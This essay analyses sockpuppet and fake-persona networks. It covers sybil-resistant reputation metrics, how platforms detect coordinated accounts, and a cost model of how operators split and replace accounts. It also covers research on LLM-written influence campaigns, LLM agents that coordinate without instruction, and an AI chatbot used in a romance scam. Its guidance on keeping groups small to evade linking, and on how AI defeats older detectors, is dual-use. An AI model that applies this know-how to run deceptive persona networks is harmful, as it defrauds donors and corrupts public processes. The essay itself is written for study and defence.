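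The limit of 3 applies to the group only if the measure counts the flow to all the puppets together. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, point out that a site that scores accounts one at a time loses this protection. The same three units of trust could count toward the first puppet's score and again toward the second's. No puppet could score above 3, but the scores of 1,000 puppets could add up to 3,000. If Maria gives $5 to every account that scores at least 3, the operator could collect $5,000. Some systems do count the flow jointly. Prost's example is the Advogato metric, which sends trust out from a chosen starting account and so limits how many false identities the system can accept.

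Max-flow may also let an operator harm competitors. Stannat and colleagues write that it prevents puppets from overtaking anyone who ranked above the operator, but Loiseau (2016) states in a set of lecture slides, *Network Economics*, that it doesn't. Loiseau seems to be right, at least if operators can withdraw recommendations. An operator who had been recommending a rival could stop, which might lower the rival's score enough for the operator to overtake her.

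These defences work best when honest people rarely recommend puppets. Prost notes that several well-known methods for finding false accounts assume that few links connect them to the honest part of a network. AI could undermine that assumption. If each of 1,000 personas spent months befriending people, the crowd might have 50,000 links to honest people, and max-flow would let a great deal of trust through. But a single account with the same 50,000 links would receive just as much trust, and dividing them among 1,000 personas would leave each with only 50 to show a cautious donor.

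### Sites that simply count

Many real sites don't measure trust in this way. Twitter displayed a follower count that Munger could buy, and eBay displayed positive feedback minus negative. Puppets can inflate such counts. Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, observes that many reputation systems are open to manipulation and are protected only by secret algorithms, low stakes or outside information about who is malicious. Sybilproof reputation theory therefore shows what a careful site could do, but an operator can choose a less careful one.

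Markets in which AI agents buy services from one another have the same weakness. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, studied 66 million payments through x402, a system that lets software pay for online services automatically. The typical payment was one cent, and the payments came to $6.1 million over 157 days. A simple way to rank the sellers is to count how many buyers each has had, but an operator can set up extra buyer accounts and pay itself. The cost of faking a payment depends on who is on each side of it:

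| Payment | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|
| From one of its own accounts to another | The transaction fee |
| From its own account to an honest seller | The full price plus the fee |
| From an honest buyer to an honest seller | The operator can't fake this |

Ramji and colleagues cite an estimate that manipulating a typical seller's reputation in such a market costs $0.0027. They propose instead to rate sellers by following payments outward from the individual buyer. A new seller gets a good rating if its customers also pay sellers that this buyer already uses. An operator's fake customers would have to spend real money at honest businesses to copy that pattern.

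In simulated attacks on the ratings of 813 buyers, manipulating the best-performing version of the new rating cost about 20% of what those buyers spent in total, compared with 0.9% for a standard recommendation method. The new rating was also more useful to honest buyers, so in this market, resisting puppets didn't require a less informative rating. Its top choice matched the new seller a buyer went on to use in 23.6% of cases, compared with 3.7% for a ranking by number of buyers.

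However, 20% of a small amount of spending is still small, and a well-funded operator might pay it. The security guarantee also applies only if the operator doesn't control any seller the buyer already uses. An operator with one established business could use that business to vouch for new accounts, so the defence against crowds would make a trusted identity even more valuable to a dishonest operator.

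Simple counts are still used partly because they work for everyone. A flow measure has no starting point for a visitor who has never bought anything, and Ramji and colleagues' system can't rate sellers that have no connection to the buyer. Prost instead proposes scoring accounts on several signals and ranking them by their weakest one, so that inflating a single count doesn't help. In Prost's simulations on invented data, networks of fake identities lost rank once they manipulated more than a small amount, but the rankings of honest accounts also became less accurate.

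### Age is easier to copy than a record

People often judge an account by its age, which is weak evidence because an operator can age many accounts at once. Someone who registers 1,000 accounts today will have 1,000 one-year-old accounts next year. Operators do stockpile accounts for later use, such as those warehoused in Pakistan. When Swanson ran his experiment, eBay marked new members with a sunglasses icon that disappeared after 30 days, whether or not they had sold anything.

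An account's activity is also weak evidence that it is genuine, because a language model can now fill 1,000 accounts with plausible posts and replies to one another. Munger's accounts passed as genuine with much less activity.

Dealings with real people, by contrast, can't be produced in bulk. Giving each of 1,000 names a record of 50 satisfied customers takes 50,000 sales, and the operator has to deliver the goods each time. An operator could instead invent the customers. eBay let users leave feedback only after completing a sale, but Resnick and colleagues' fictitious buyers met that requirement by buying items from Swanson's new names, then left negative feedback. The same method would work for praise, so the reliability of a feedback score depends on how well the site can tell real customers from fake ones.

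A genuine record can also mislead people if the name is sold. Friedman and Resnick discuss a model by the economist Steven Tadelis in which skilled sellers can sell their names to less skilled ones, which makes names less informative but not worthless. Buying an old account may be the cheapest way to copy an established identity, but an operator who wants 1,000 of them has to find 1,000 people willing to sell.

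The flood-relief organiser's three earlier appeals are hard to copy for a similar reason. If Maria asks to speak to someone who gave last time, the organiser can introduce her to a donor whom her friends may know. A puppet can claim the same history and post convincing receipts within minutes, but it can only introduce her to another puppet.

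## How are linked accounts found, and why are they removed together?

Accounts run by one operator usually have other things in common, so an investigator who identifies one can use it to look for the rest. How well this works affects how long the personas survive and whether the operator loses them one at a time or all at once.

### From one account to the rest

In 2015, Wikipedia's volunteer editors uncovered a group of sockpuppet accounts and named the case Orangemoody, after the first account they identified. The operator approached businesses and minor artists whose articles Wikipedia had turned down, posed as an experienced editor, and offered to get the article published for a fee. Some customers then had to keep paying to protect their articles from deletion. Some of the accounts wrote articles and others approved them. A few trusted volunteers, who can see which IP addresses an account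 has recently used, combined this evidence with the accounts' editing habits. That August, editors blocked 381 accounts and deleted 210 articles, so customers also lost what they had paid for.

Commercial platforms have more data, but their investigations can start from equally small leads. Meta's August *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes several that began with outside leads. Email addresses from a US centre that coordinates work on elder fraud led Meta to more than 2,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts, mostly from Ghana and Nigeria. An initial set of advertising accounts shared by another partner led to a network of more than 10,000 accounts and other items that targeted older Americans.

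Shared technical traces often connect the first account found to others. Meta removed a network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that told people they had won a prize and then asked them to buy gift cards to claim it. The operators presented the accounts as being in many countries, but used a small number of devices to connect to a very large share of them, and Meta traced the core of the network to people in Nigeria. The posts also contained coded strings, which the operators apparently used to track their campaigns.

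A shared device proves little by itself, since families and internet café customers share devices too. Investigators therefore also compare what accounts do and when. This mattered in a case like the 1,000 strangers asking for flood relief. About 5,000 Instagram accounts, run mainly from Uganda, posed as animal rescuers and other charities and asked people in rich countries for money. They made few connections with other users, and their victims seldom complained, because donors expect nothing in return and many never realise they were cheated. But the same animals or footage sometimes appeared on many accounts at once. Meta now looks for a combination of donation requests, links to outside payment services and signs of coordination.

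Each account investigators identify gives them more devices, images and links to search for. Whether an account is linked to the others therefore depends on the whole set as well as on how carefully the operator runs that account.

### Comparing accounts by what they post

Outside researchers can't see devices or registration details, but they can compare public posts. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) set out a general way to do this in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*. They assume that real users act more or less independently, so they treat a surprising similarity between two accounts as evidence of coordination.

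Researchers start by choosing something to compare, such as links, images, hashtags, retweets or posting times. They record which accounts shared which items, and then calculate how similar each pair of accounts is. Popular items have to count for less, because thousands of unconnected people may share the same news story. A common way to do this is to weight each item by its rarity:

*weight = ln(all accounts ÷ accounts that shared the item)*

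The similarity of two accounts is then:

*similarity = S(both) ÷ √(S(first) × S(second))*

Here S is the sum of the squared weights of the items shared by both accounts, by the first, or by the second. The result runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (exactly the same items).

Suppose 1,000 accounts post about a flood. Half of them share a newspaper's report, so it gets a weight of about 0.7. Only four accounts share each of three obscure donation sites, so each site gets a weight of about 5.5. Ana shares the newspaper report and sites 1 and 2. Ben shares the report and all three sites. Cal shares the report and sites 2 and 3. Dee shares the report and a recipe blog that is as obscure as the donation sites.

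| Pair | Similarity if every item counts equally | Similarity with rare items counting more |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Ben and Cal | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Ana and Cal | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Ana and Dee | 0.41 | 0.01 |

The weighting barely changes the similarity between Ana and Ben but nearly eliminates the similarity between Ana and Dee, who have only the newspaper report in common. Finally, the researchers discard weak connections and see which accounts still form a group. If they keep only similarities above 0.6, Ana connects to Ben and Ben to Cal. Ana and Cal aren't similar enough to connect directly, but they are in the same group because both connect to Ben. The method can therefore link two of an operator's accounts even when they have little in common.

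In three of their five case studies, Pacheco and colleagues kept only the strongest 1% or 0.5% of connections. Another case study examined accounts that took turns using the same user names. One group of six accounts shared seven names, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and seems to have posed as political fundraisers to take money from both sides. A donor who saw only one of the names might have thought it was genuine.

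The method finds coordination, which isn't always deceptive. In the case study on hashtags, the largest group on one day was 404 accounts that posted through an app called Backfire Trump, which tweeted at President Trump about gun deaths. People who join a protest campaign may agree to use the same hashtags, and the share buttons on news sites produce identical messages from people who have never met. Many of the coordinated accounts behaved like humans, so looking for bots wouldn't have been enough to find them. Pacheco and colleagues recommend inspecting each group by hand.

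### How accurate is this?

Twitter published the posting histories of accounts it had suspended for taking part in state-backed operations, which gave researchers approximate ground truth for testing detection methods. In *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023) used 49 million tweets from operations in six countries and from ordinary users who had posted the same hashtags during the same periods. They compared accounts on five behaviours: sharing the same links, retweeting the same tweets, using the same sequences of hashtags, retweeting very quickly, and posting similar text.

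No single behaviour worked well everywhere. Researchers often score a detector by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random account from an operation as more suspicious than a random ordinary account. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With settings from earlier studies, the five behaviours scored between 0.47 and 0.61 on average, and the best settings raised this only to between 0.52 and 0.72. Shared links connected 94% of the accounts in Russian operations but only 44% in the Cuban one, where retweets of the same tweets connected 94%.

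Combining all five behaviours helped a lot, as did counting how many other accounts each account resembled instead of measuring how closely it resembled any single one. The resulting method scored 0.83 on average without training on known cases. Luceri and colleagues also trained a classifier on labelled accounts from all six countries together. Of the accounts it flagged, 95% belonged to operations, and it found 70% of the operations' accounts. If it performed equally well on the 1,000 strangers, it would find 700 of them, and investigators could use those as leads to search for the other 300.

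That 95% would probably be much lower on a real platform. The dataset contained about 9,700 accounts from operations and 159,000 ordinary ones. If the test kept those proportions, the classifier wrongly flagged about one ordinary account in 450. On a platform where only one account in 1,000 belonged to an operation, a classifier with the same error rates would flag about three ordinary accounts for each operation account it caught. The comparison may also have been too easy, because the dataset included the full histories of the suspended accounts but no more than 100 tweets from each ordinary user.

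More recent tests have used a collection of 26 labelled operations. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) again found that methods based on one kind of behaviour varied considerably, and that counting shared retweets failed on Iranian campaigns. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (2026) reports closer agreement with the labels than earlier work, but concludes that the structure of a similarity network isn't enough to identify coordination. Whether a campaign should be detectable at all depends partly on how researchers assume unconnected people behave. *Setting the clock* (2026) explains that the choice of time window also determines whether two similar actions count as coordination or coincidence.

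For these reasons, a similarity network is best used to choose which accounts to investigate. Platforms can check the results against device, payment and registration records that outside researchers don't have, so the published accuracy figures may understate how accurate a platform can be.

### Accounts that haven't done anything yet

None of these comparisons works on an account that has never posted. Meta disabled more than 575,000 mostly dormant Facebook accounts that had been mass-produced, mainly in Pakistan. It identified many of them by their names, which a program seems to have generated in Hindi script without regard for how the language works, producing unpronounceable combinations. Meta compares one to naming a person "SSSSS KKKKK". Registration details also set the accounts apart from those real people create.

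Meta thinks the operator created the accounts in bursts and was storing them so they would look old and legitimate when someone used them. The operator may have planned to sell the accounts, though Meta can't rule out that the operator would have used them.

When one program creates many accounts, they may share features from the day they register. A platform that spots those features can remove all of the accounts before any of them asks anyone for anything. Anyone who had bought a few of the Pakistani accounts would presumably have lost them too, however carefully they had used them.

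### Does AI hide the connections?

Ordinary-looking AI messages are a serious problem for anyone who has to judge posts one at a time. They are less of a problem for methods that compare accounts, which never depended on a single post looking suspicious. The argument that AI will defeat these methods starts from how hard individual messages are to spot. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) cites evidence that people recognise AI-written text only 50% to 52% of the time, and argues that coordinated influence shows up only in the combined effect of many messages.

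Meta's experience so far suggests that defenders have the advantage. Every network that its August report describes as coordinated inauthentic behaviour used generative AI, some only for profile pictures and others to automate much of their content production. Meta says it still found these networks through their behaviour, technical indicators and connections to one another. It warns that this advantage is "real but not permanent". Agents that can plan and adapt by themselves might change that, though Meta had not yet seen threat actors use them extensively.

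Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested the question directly in *TeleTwin*. They collected messages from 195 real Telegram channels that covered the wars in the Middle East. For each simulated campaign, they added posts from 5 to 20 invented channels to this collection. A language model wrote the posts, which mixed ordinary news with a fictional story, such as a rumour about a new humanitarian corridor. The researchers did not publish any of these posts on Telegram. Because they had planted the campaigns, they knew exactly which channels a detector should find.

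Three older kinds of detector look for identical text, shared links and simultaneous posting, respectively. Each was perfect or nearly perfect on campaigns that showed its pattern, but no better than guessing on the rest. AI makes these patterns easy to avoid, so the older detectors offer little protection against an operator who uses AI.

A detector that compared the meaning of posts did much better. It scored 1.00, the maximum, on every campaign whose channels each pushed the story four times a day, even when the AI had worded every post differently or written half of them in Russian. It did worse when each channel pushed a vague story only once a day. Despite scores of 0.87 and 0.94 on these campaigns, on average no more than one of the ten channels it ranked as most suspicious belonged to the campaign. Lowering the threshold enough to catch 80% of the channels in the hardest campaign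 meant also flagging about 17% of the genuine ones. It wrongly flagged 27% of the genuine channels aligned with Iran and none of the Israeli ones, although there were only eight Israeli channels.

A quiet campaign also reaches fewer people, so the operator may only be exchanging reach for survival, two of the three quantities that decide how much help they get. That might suit someone who wants large favours from a few people better than someone who wants small gifts from many. The detectors in this test were also limited to public messages from new channels over two weeks, whereas a platform would have more evidence and a patient operator would have more time.

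AI could also make detection harder by changing how everyone else writes. Antonakaki and Ioannidis simulated Telegram with a language model writing for nearly all the independent channels too, and every detector failed. Those channels were about 40 times more similar to one another than real ones, so the campaign no longer stood out. Some had also picked up the campaign's story, which made them look like part of it. If people start writing most of their posts with AI, platforms might face a milder version of this problem.

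However, AI agents that share a goal may become alike without being told to. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a social network in which 10 AI agents promoted a political candidate and a hashtag among 40 others acting as ordinary users. Even when the 10 didn't know who their allies were, 82% of their re-shares were of one another's posts. The share rose to 96% when the researchers told them who their allies were. Their posts had an average similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.62 for the ordinary users, and what they re-shared was more than twice as similar as what the ordinary users re-shared. Letting the 10 discuss strategy and vote on it made only a small difference.

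Similarity networks are used to find these patterns, but Orlando and colleagues didn't run a detector. All the agents used the same model. The 10 campaigners also had nearly the same instructions, while the ordinary users had varied profiles based on real people, so part of the gap comes from the experiment's setup. With only 50 agents and three runs of each version, the experiment is weak evidence about a large operation on a real site.

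Many real operators have also been less careful than they could be. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) examined posts from the start of the war in 2023 and found coordination that still relied on copied text and concentrated retweeting. Operators will probably improve, and detectors trained only on past campaigns may then miss them. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (November 2026) therefore trains detectors against simulated agents that adapt in response.

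The evidence so far suggests that AI removes the most obvious similarities between accounts but leaves others that take more work to find. It doesn't yet support the claim that a swarm of AI personas would be undetectable.

### The networks nobody has caught

Almost everything known about detection comes from operations that somebody detected. Suppose 100 operations are running. Fifty use the same devices for many accounts, and platforms catch 40 of these. The other 50 don't, and platforms catch two. Shared devices would then appear in 40 of the 42 known operations, or 95%. A detector that looked for shared devices would seem to catch nearly every operation, even though it would miss half of them.

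The main reason to be cautious about Meta's assessment is that it can't include networks that left no behavioural signals. The same problem affects its totals by country. Meta has removed 53 networks from Russia, 41 from Iran and 14 from China since it began reporting, but these totals may reflect where Meta looks and who makes mistakes as much as who runs the most operations.

Meta also decides which of its own cases to publish, and it has an interest in appearing to be in control. But it does publish technical indicators that outsiders can check, and it admits when others noticed something first. For example, it found the Russian network behind a fake think tank, the International Burke Institute, after a tip from OpenAI. The tip suggests that Meta's own signals either hadn't picked up the network or hadn't led to action.

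Academic tests have the same bias when researchers treat platforms' decisions as the right answers. Luceri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside Twitter knows exactly how it identified the accounts in their data. A method that agrees with Twitter's labels may detect only what Twitter could already find. Planted campaigns such as those in *TeleTwin* avoid this problem but are artificial.

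Takedown records may leave out the most successful examples of both crowds and trusted identities, so it isn't obvious which way they bias a comparison of the two. Some large networks may have lasted for years and won a great deal of help without anyone noticing. But one invented person with no supporting accounts is probably even harder to find by these methods, since there is no group for the account to resemble.

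### Why the whole network goes

Gleicher, then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, explained in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) that most of what these campaigns post isn't provably false and would be acceptable if it came from real people. The company therefore acts on deceptive behaviour, not on what the accounts say or who runs them. Meta described its policy the same way in 2026.

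The accounts break this rule because one person is posing as all 1,000 strangers. Any one of the strangers could lawfully ask for flood donations, and a moderator who read her posts might find nothing to remove. But evidence that one person runs the accounts applies to every account in the group, including those that have posted only about the weather. Leaving some of them in place would also help the operator rebuild.

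The rule covers genuine accounts too. Gleicher wrote that in domestic campaigns where fake accounts are central, the company would remove "all inauthentic and authentic accounts, Pages and groups directly involved". For foreign and government campaigns, it promised to remove everything on the platform that belonged to the operation or to the people and organisations behind it. The company permanently bans organisations that it decides exist mainly to run such campaigns.

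The known organiser risks little by asking for money under her own name, but if she also runs 1,000 fake supporters, her account becomes part of the network. She could then lose the identity that took her three appeals to build.

Removing accounts together also makes a mistake more harmful. If investigators wrongly conclude that a single operator runs the accounts of a group of like-minded people, all of them can lose their accounts at once. The uneven errors in the Telegram test suggest that this mistake would affect some political communities more than others.

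Meta says that disrupting an operation often displaces the threat instead of eliminating it, and the people behind Russia's Doppelganger campaign keep returning. Meta looks for connections to networks it has already removed, so a returning operator has to avoid links to those networks as well as links among its new accounts.

### What happens on other platforms

Companies can extend a takedown by telling one another what they have found. Meta exchanges information about fraud with more than 95 partners. In May 2026 it worked with the US Department of Justice, the Thai police and several companies against scam centres in Southeast Asia. Meta removed more than 1.4 million accounts, Pages and groups, Microsoft suspended about 20,000 accounts, and Coinbase froze more than $3 million in cryptocurrency. SpaceX cut off thousands of satellite internet kits that the centres relied on, and the police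 made 63 arrests.

Companies don't always act on what they are told, though. In 2023 Meta published a list of hundreds of fake accounts and websites from operations in China, Turkey, Iran and Russia, spread over 16 platforms. A week later, the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a team at the German Marshall Fund, checked what the other companies had done:

| Platform | Share of the listed accounts removed |
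|---|---|
| Reddit | 95% |
| TikTok | 62% |
| Medium | 40% |
| X | 10% |
| 11 other platforms | None |

TikTok's figure had been lower until *The Guardian* reported on the accounts. These percentages are based on small numbers, since the list included only 62 accounts on Reddit, 50 on Medium and 48 on X. Most of the accounts had attracted hardly any audience, so some companies may have thought they weren't worth removing. A week is also a short time to check another company's findings. But these companies had the account names, so they didn't need to detect anything. An operator could have lost every account on Facebook and still had nearly all of them on X.

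## When does adding accounts pay, if losing one can mean losing all?

Each added persona lets an operator ask more people for help, but it also gives investigators another chance to find the network. A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate this tradeoff.

### One identity against 1,000 linked accounts

Suppose investigators find each account at a constant rate *h*, regardless of its age. If *h* is 0.02 a month, they find about 2% of accounts each month, and an account lasts 50 months on average (1 ÷ 0.02).

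Now suppose an operator runs *n* accounts that are fully linked, so that a platform that finds one removes them all. With 1,000 accounts, investigators have 1,000 ways to make the first discovery, so it comes 1,000 times sooner:

*average life of one identity = 1 ÷ h = 50 months*

*average life of n linked accounts = 1 ÷ (n × h) = 0.05 months, or about 1.5 days*

A thousand accounts running for 0.05 months add up to 50 account-months, the same as the single identity. The total is the same for any number of linked accounts. If every account brings in the same amount of help each month, the 1,000 linked accounts bring in no more than one account would, although they do it in a day and a half instead of four years.

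The network does much worse if people trust older accounts more. Suppose the help an account receives each month is proportional to its age. An account that lasts twice as long then receives four times as much help in total, because it has twice as many months and averages twice as much help per month. Each linked account lasts a thousandth as long as the single identity, so it receives a millionth as much help, and all 1,000 together receive a thousandth as much as the single identity.

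### Dividing the accounts into groups

An operator can give each group of accounts its own devices, payment methods and content, so that finding one account exposes only its own group. With *k* accounts in each group, there are n ÷ k groups, and each behaves like a small linked network. Compared with one identity, the total help is:

*n ÷ k, if an account brings in the same amount every month*

*n ÷ k², if the amount rises with the account's age*

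For 1,000 accounts and an h of 0.02 a month, this gives:

| Accounts per group | Number of groups | Average life of a group | Total help compared with one identity, constant amount | Total help compared with one identity, amount rising with age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 50 months | 1,000 times | 1,000 times |
| 10 | 100 | 5 months | 100 times | 10 times |
| 50 | 20 | 1 month | 20 times | 0.4 times |
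| 1,000 | 1 | 1.5 days | Equal | 0.001 times |

Adding an account to an existing group doesn't increase the total help the operator receives, because it shortens the life of the other accounts by just enough to cancel out the help it brings in. If older accounts receive more help, the addition reduces the total. Only accounts that start a new group increase the total. When help rises with age, dividing n accounts into groups of k beats a single identity only if k is below the square root of n. For 1,000 accounts, that means groups of 31 or fewer.

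### How far the assumptions can bend

The table favours using many personas because it assumes that each one brings in as much as the single identity would at the same age. In the flood-relief example, the organiser got 20 gifts a week and each of the 1,000 strangers got 0.02. At that ratio, every figure in the table falls by a factor of 1,000. Groups of 50 would bring in 2% of what the organiser does, and even 1,000 completely separate accounts would only match her.

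However, assuming that an account's value rises in a straight line with its age probably overstates how much a record helps with small requests. On eBay, buyers paid an established postcard dealer only about 8% more than they paid new seller accounts. The constant column is probably more accurate for cheap goods and one-click favours, and the rising column for jobs and large gifts.

A well-known identity may also attract more scrutiny than an obscure account. If fame makes discovery *m* times as likely each month and help arrives at a constant rate, a single identity brings in 1/*m* as much help, which is less than the linked network receives whenever *m* exceeds 1. If the rate of help rises with the identity's age, it brings in 1/*m*² as much, but still more than 1,000 linked accounts until its monthly chance of discovery is about 32 times that of one of them. This added risk matters most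 for an invented person. Journalists who look into the flood-relief organiser will find a real woman with real receipts, although she could still lose her account to a hacker or a platform's mistake.

Takedowns are also often incomplete. Suppose each one removes 70% of the remaining accounts, the share that Luceri and colleagues' classifier found. The network shrinks from 1,000 accounts to 300, then 90, 27, 8 and 2. Each stage lasts longer, because fewer accounts are left that could expose the network, and each adds 50 account-months on average. If accounts received help at a constant rate, the network would get six or seven times as much as one identity. Even if help rose with an account's age, the network would get roughly as much as one identity, because a few accounts would survive long enough to grow old.

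Averages also don't show the risk of having no working accounts on a particular day. Someone who needs an account a month from now, perhaps for an election, has a 98% chance of still having it if they rely on a single identity. With 20 independent groups of 50 accounts, each group has only a 37% chance of lasting the month, but the chance that at least one survives is 99.99%, and on average about seven do. Over a year, the single identity is more likely to last, with a 79% chance of surviving compared with about a 0.01% chance that any of the 20 groups does.

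### The price of starting again

The most important assumption is that operators don't replace the accounts they lose. If they can rebuild a network as soon as it falls, all 1,000 accounts are always running. If each account then receives help at a constant rate, the network brings in 1,000 times as much as one identity, however closely the accounts are linked. If help rises with age, the linked network brings in only as much as a single identity that the operator also replaces. The network has 1,000 times as many accounts, but they are on average a thousandth as old because each takedown resets their ages to zero. Accounts linked only in groups of 50 would bring in 20 times as much as the single identity.

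Replacing a lost account is cheap. Most platforms ask a new user to enter a code sent by text message, and vendors with large banks of SIM cards sell these codes to people who want accounts in bulk. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced an index of these prices covering 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, a code cost an average of $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK and $0.26 in the US over the year to July 2025. The average was $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are more expensive and buyers have to show photo ID.

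Investigators who find 2% of accounts a month would make 20 discoveries a month in a network of 1,000. The operator's bill depends on how many accounts fall with each one:

| Accounts per group | Accounts to replace each month | Cost at the US price | Cost at the Japanese price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | $5 | $99 |
| 50 | 1,000 | $260 | $4,930 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | $5,200 | $98,600 |

At American prices, even the fully linked network would cost little compared with the $90,000 or more a month that the Internet Research Agency would have paid people to run 1,000 accounts by hand. Now that a model can do the writing, an operator can afford to lose many accounts.

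These prices cover only the code, and cheap codes may cost more in the end. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one big provider and over 90% of the time with another. Much of the difference came from the type of SIM. Virtual numbers often carry data showing that they belong to a business service, and many platforms now block them. Some platforms also ban an internet address after a failed registration. One reason to pay more for a physical SIM is therefore to lower h. Codes also don't come with an account history, so an operator who needs an account that people already trust has to build up that history over time or buy an account from someone who has.

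Price changes suggest what buyers want. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of codes rose 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, where other users can see which country a phone number comes from. The researchers found no link between elections and prices for platforms such as Facebook, where someone can register an account in one country and use it in another. People who wanted older accounts would presumably have bought them much earlier. But the researchers tracked prices and stock, not buyers, so they could only infer that influence operations caused the extra demand.

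### Systems that count identities

The model predicts that crowds of fake personas do best when rewards come quickly or when a system gives every identity the same reward. Computer scientists have worried about the second case since the early days of peer-to-peer networks, in which users' computers store one another's files. Such a network keeps each file on several computers in case one fails or cheats, but the extra copies offer no protection if one attacker owns all the computers. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* named this problem and showed why it is so hard to prevent.

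If no authority verifies identities, members can ask newcomers to prove they are separate by doing something one computer couldn't do alone, such as solving many puzzles at once. Douceur proved that this fails in several ways. The puzzles have to be easy enough for the weakest honest computer, so an attacker with 1,000 times its computing power can pass as 1,000 members. Everyone also has to be tested at the same moment. Otherwise, an attacker can use the same machine to solve puzzles under one name after another, without limit.

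Requiring recommendations from existing members doesn't stop an attacker from adding identities. Suppose the network admits anyone whom ten members recommend. An attacker who gets ten identities in can have them recommend an unlimited number of others. If honest members test newcomers at different times, even an attacker with one weak computer can show a different identity to each group of ten. In a network with 1,000 honest members, that would produce 100 accepted identities.

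Douceur concluded that without a central authority a large network can't realistically prevent Sybil attacks. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* agrees that only trusted certification could eliminate them, but points out that Douceur gave no method for limiting each person to one certificate.

Tests of human effort, such as asking people to comment in their own words, have the same weakness now that language models can write the comments.

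Cryptocurrency projects face this problem directly when they run airdrops, which give free tokens to addresses that have used their software. Anyone can create as many addresses as they like, so if each qualifying address gets 500 tokens, someone with 1,000 qualifying addresses gets 500,000. If the project instead distributes tokens in proportion to the money deposited from each address, splitting the same money among 1,000 addresses gains nothing.

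Links between addresses also matter when an airdrop requires months of activity, because the project can exclude suspicious addresses before it pays. With a six-month wait and the same monthly risk of 2% per address, about 887 of 1,000 unconnected addresses would reach the payout. If losing one address meant losing its whole group, about 300 would reach it in groups of ten, and only two or three in groups of 50. Payment per identity therefore isn't enough to make a crowd worthwhile if it comes late and the accounts are easy to connect. After the payout, though, the operator can sell the tokens the same day and no longer needs the addresses.

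### What fake public comments bought

Before a US federal agency changes a rule, it has to invite the public to comment. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on whether to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing down websites. State investigators found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*, Associated Press).

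Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million comments, or about 49 cents each. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) explains that the group hired six marketing companies to persuade people to comment by offering prizes such as gift cards. The companies instead made up comments under the names of real consumers. One company used details that hackers had stolen and posted online.

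A fake comment only has to look genuine until the agency closes the file, so it hardly matters if someone exposes it soon afterwards. The attorney general published the findings in May 2021, more than three years after the repeal. Three of the marketing companies agreed to pay $4.4 million. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, and concluded that those companies hadn't broken New York law. The broadband companies had left the work to contractors, so they suffered little even when the whole fraud was exposed.

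It is much less clear that the comments changed anything. According to Arbel, internal documents described the aim as giving the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal, which suggests the campaign already expected him to favour it. The side defending net neutrality also had more fake comments, about 9.3 million to 8.5 million. A 19-year-old student in California used software to submit 7.7 million of them, and investigators couldn't trace the other 1.6 million. If the commission had decided by counting comments, the fake ones would have favoured keeping the rules.

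*Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking* argues that the alarm over such comments misunderstands rulemaking. Agencies are supposed to consider the reasons people give, not count votes. On that view, the campaign spent $4.2 million on a comment count that had no formal weight, though it could still have helped an official who wanted to point to public support.

A smaller body may be easier to influence. In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air pollution agency voted 7–5 against a plan to charge fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, which republished a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, found that more than 20,000 comments opposing the plan had come through CiviClick, which sells an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. The agency's proposals normally attract fewer than half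 a dozen comments, and insiders thought the comments had almost certainly influenced the board.

The evidence is weaker than the headline suggests, however. CiviClick's chief executive says the company contacted over half a million people from its database, and nobody outside the campaign seems to know what the AI did. Planning Magazine reports that the agency wrote to about 175 of the senders to check. Only five replied, and three said they hadn't sent anything. The board also had other reasons to hesitate. Almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups opposed the plan, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. Two changed votes would have reversed the result, so the emails could have been decisive, but so could any of these other pressures.

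### A scam that moves on after each victim

A fraudster doesn't need a lasting reputation if each victim pays before discovering the fraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes "Date Bait", a scam that very likely operated from Cambodia and targeted men in Indonesia. The scammers used social media ads to promote a fake dating service, Klub Romantis, to people interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent each man to Telegram.

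There, automated replies and human workers using ChatGPT took over. After a receptionist persona won a man's trust, a "mentor" persona pressed him to complete a series of tasks, each more expensive than the last, such as buying a VIP card or supporting his "chosen girl" in a competition. The scammers estimated how much they could take from each man in a final payment, which they called the "kill". Once he had paid as much as he could, they blocked him and closed the case.

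The dating site also had a feed that congratulated invented clients on finishing their tasks and winning prizes. But this fake crowd only supported the request, which came from one persona at a time. OpenAI thinks paid ads were a key driver of engagement.

Within each conversation, payments rose with trust, as in the harsher version of the model. But the whole relationship was probably short, and no victim needed to know how the scammers had treated anyone else. If Telegram had removed a mentor's account, the scammers would have lost the men talking to that mentor, but they had no public record built over years to lose.

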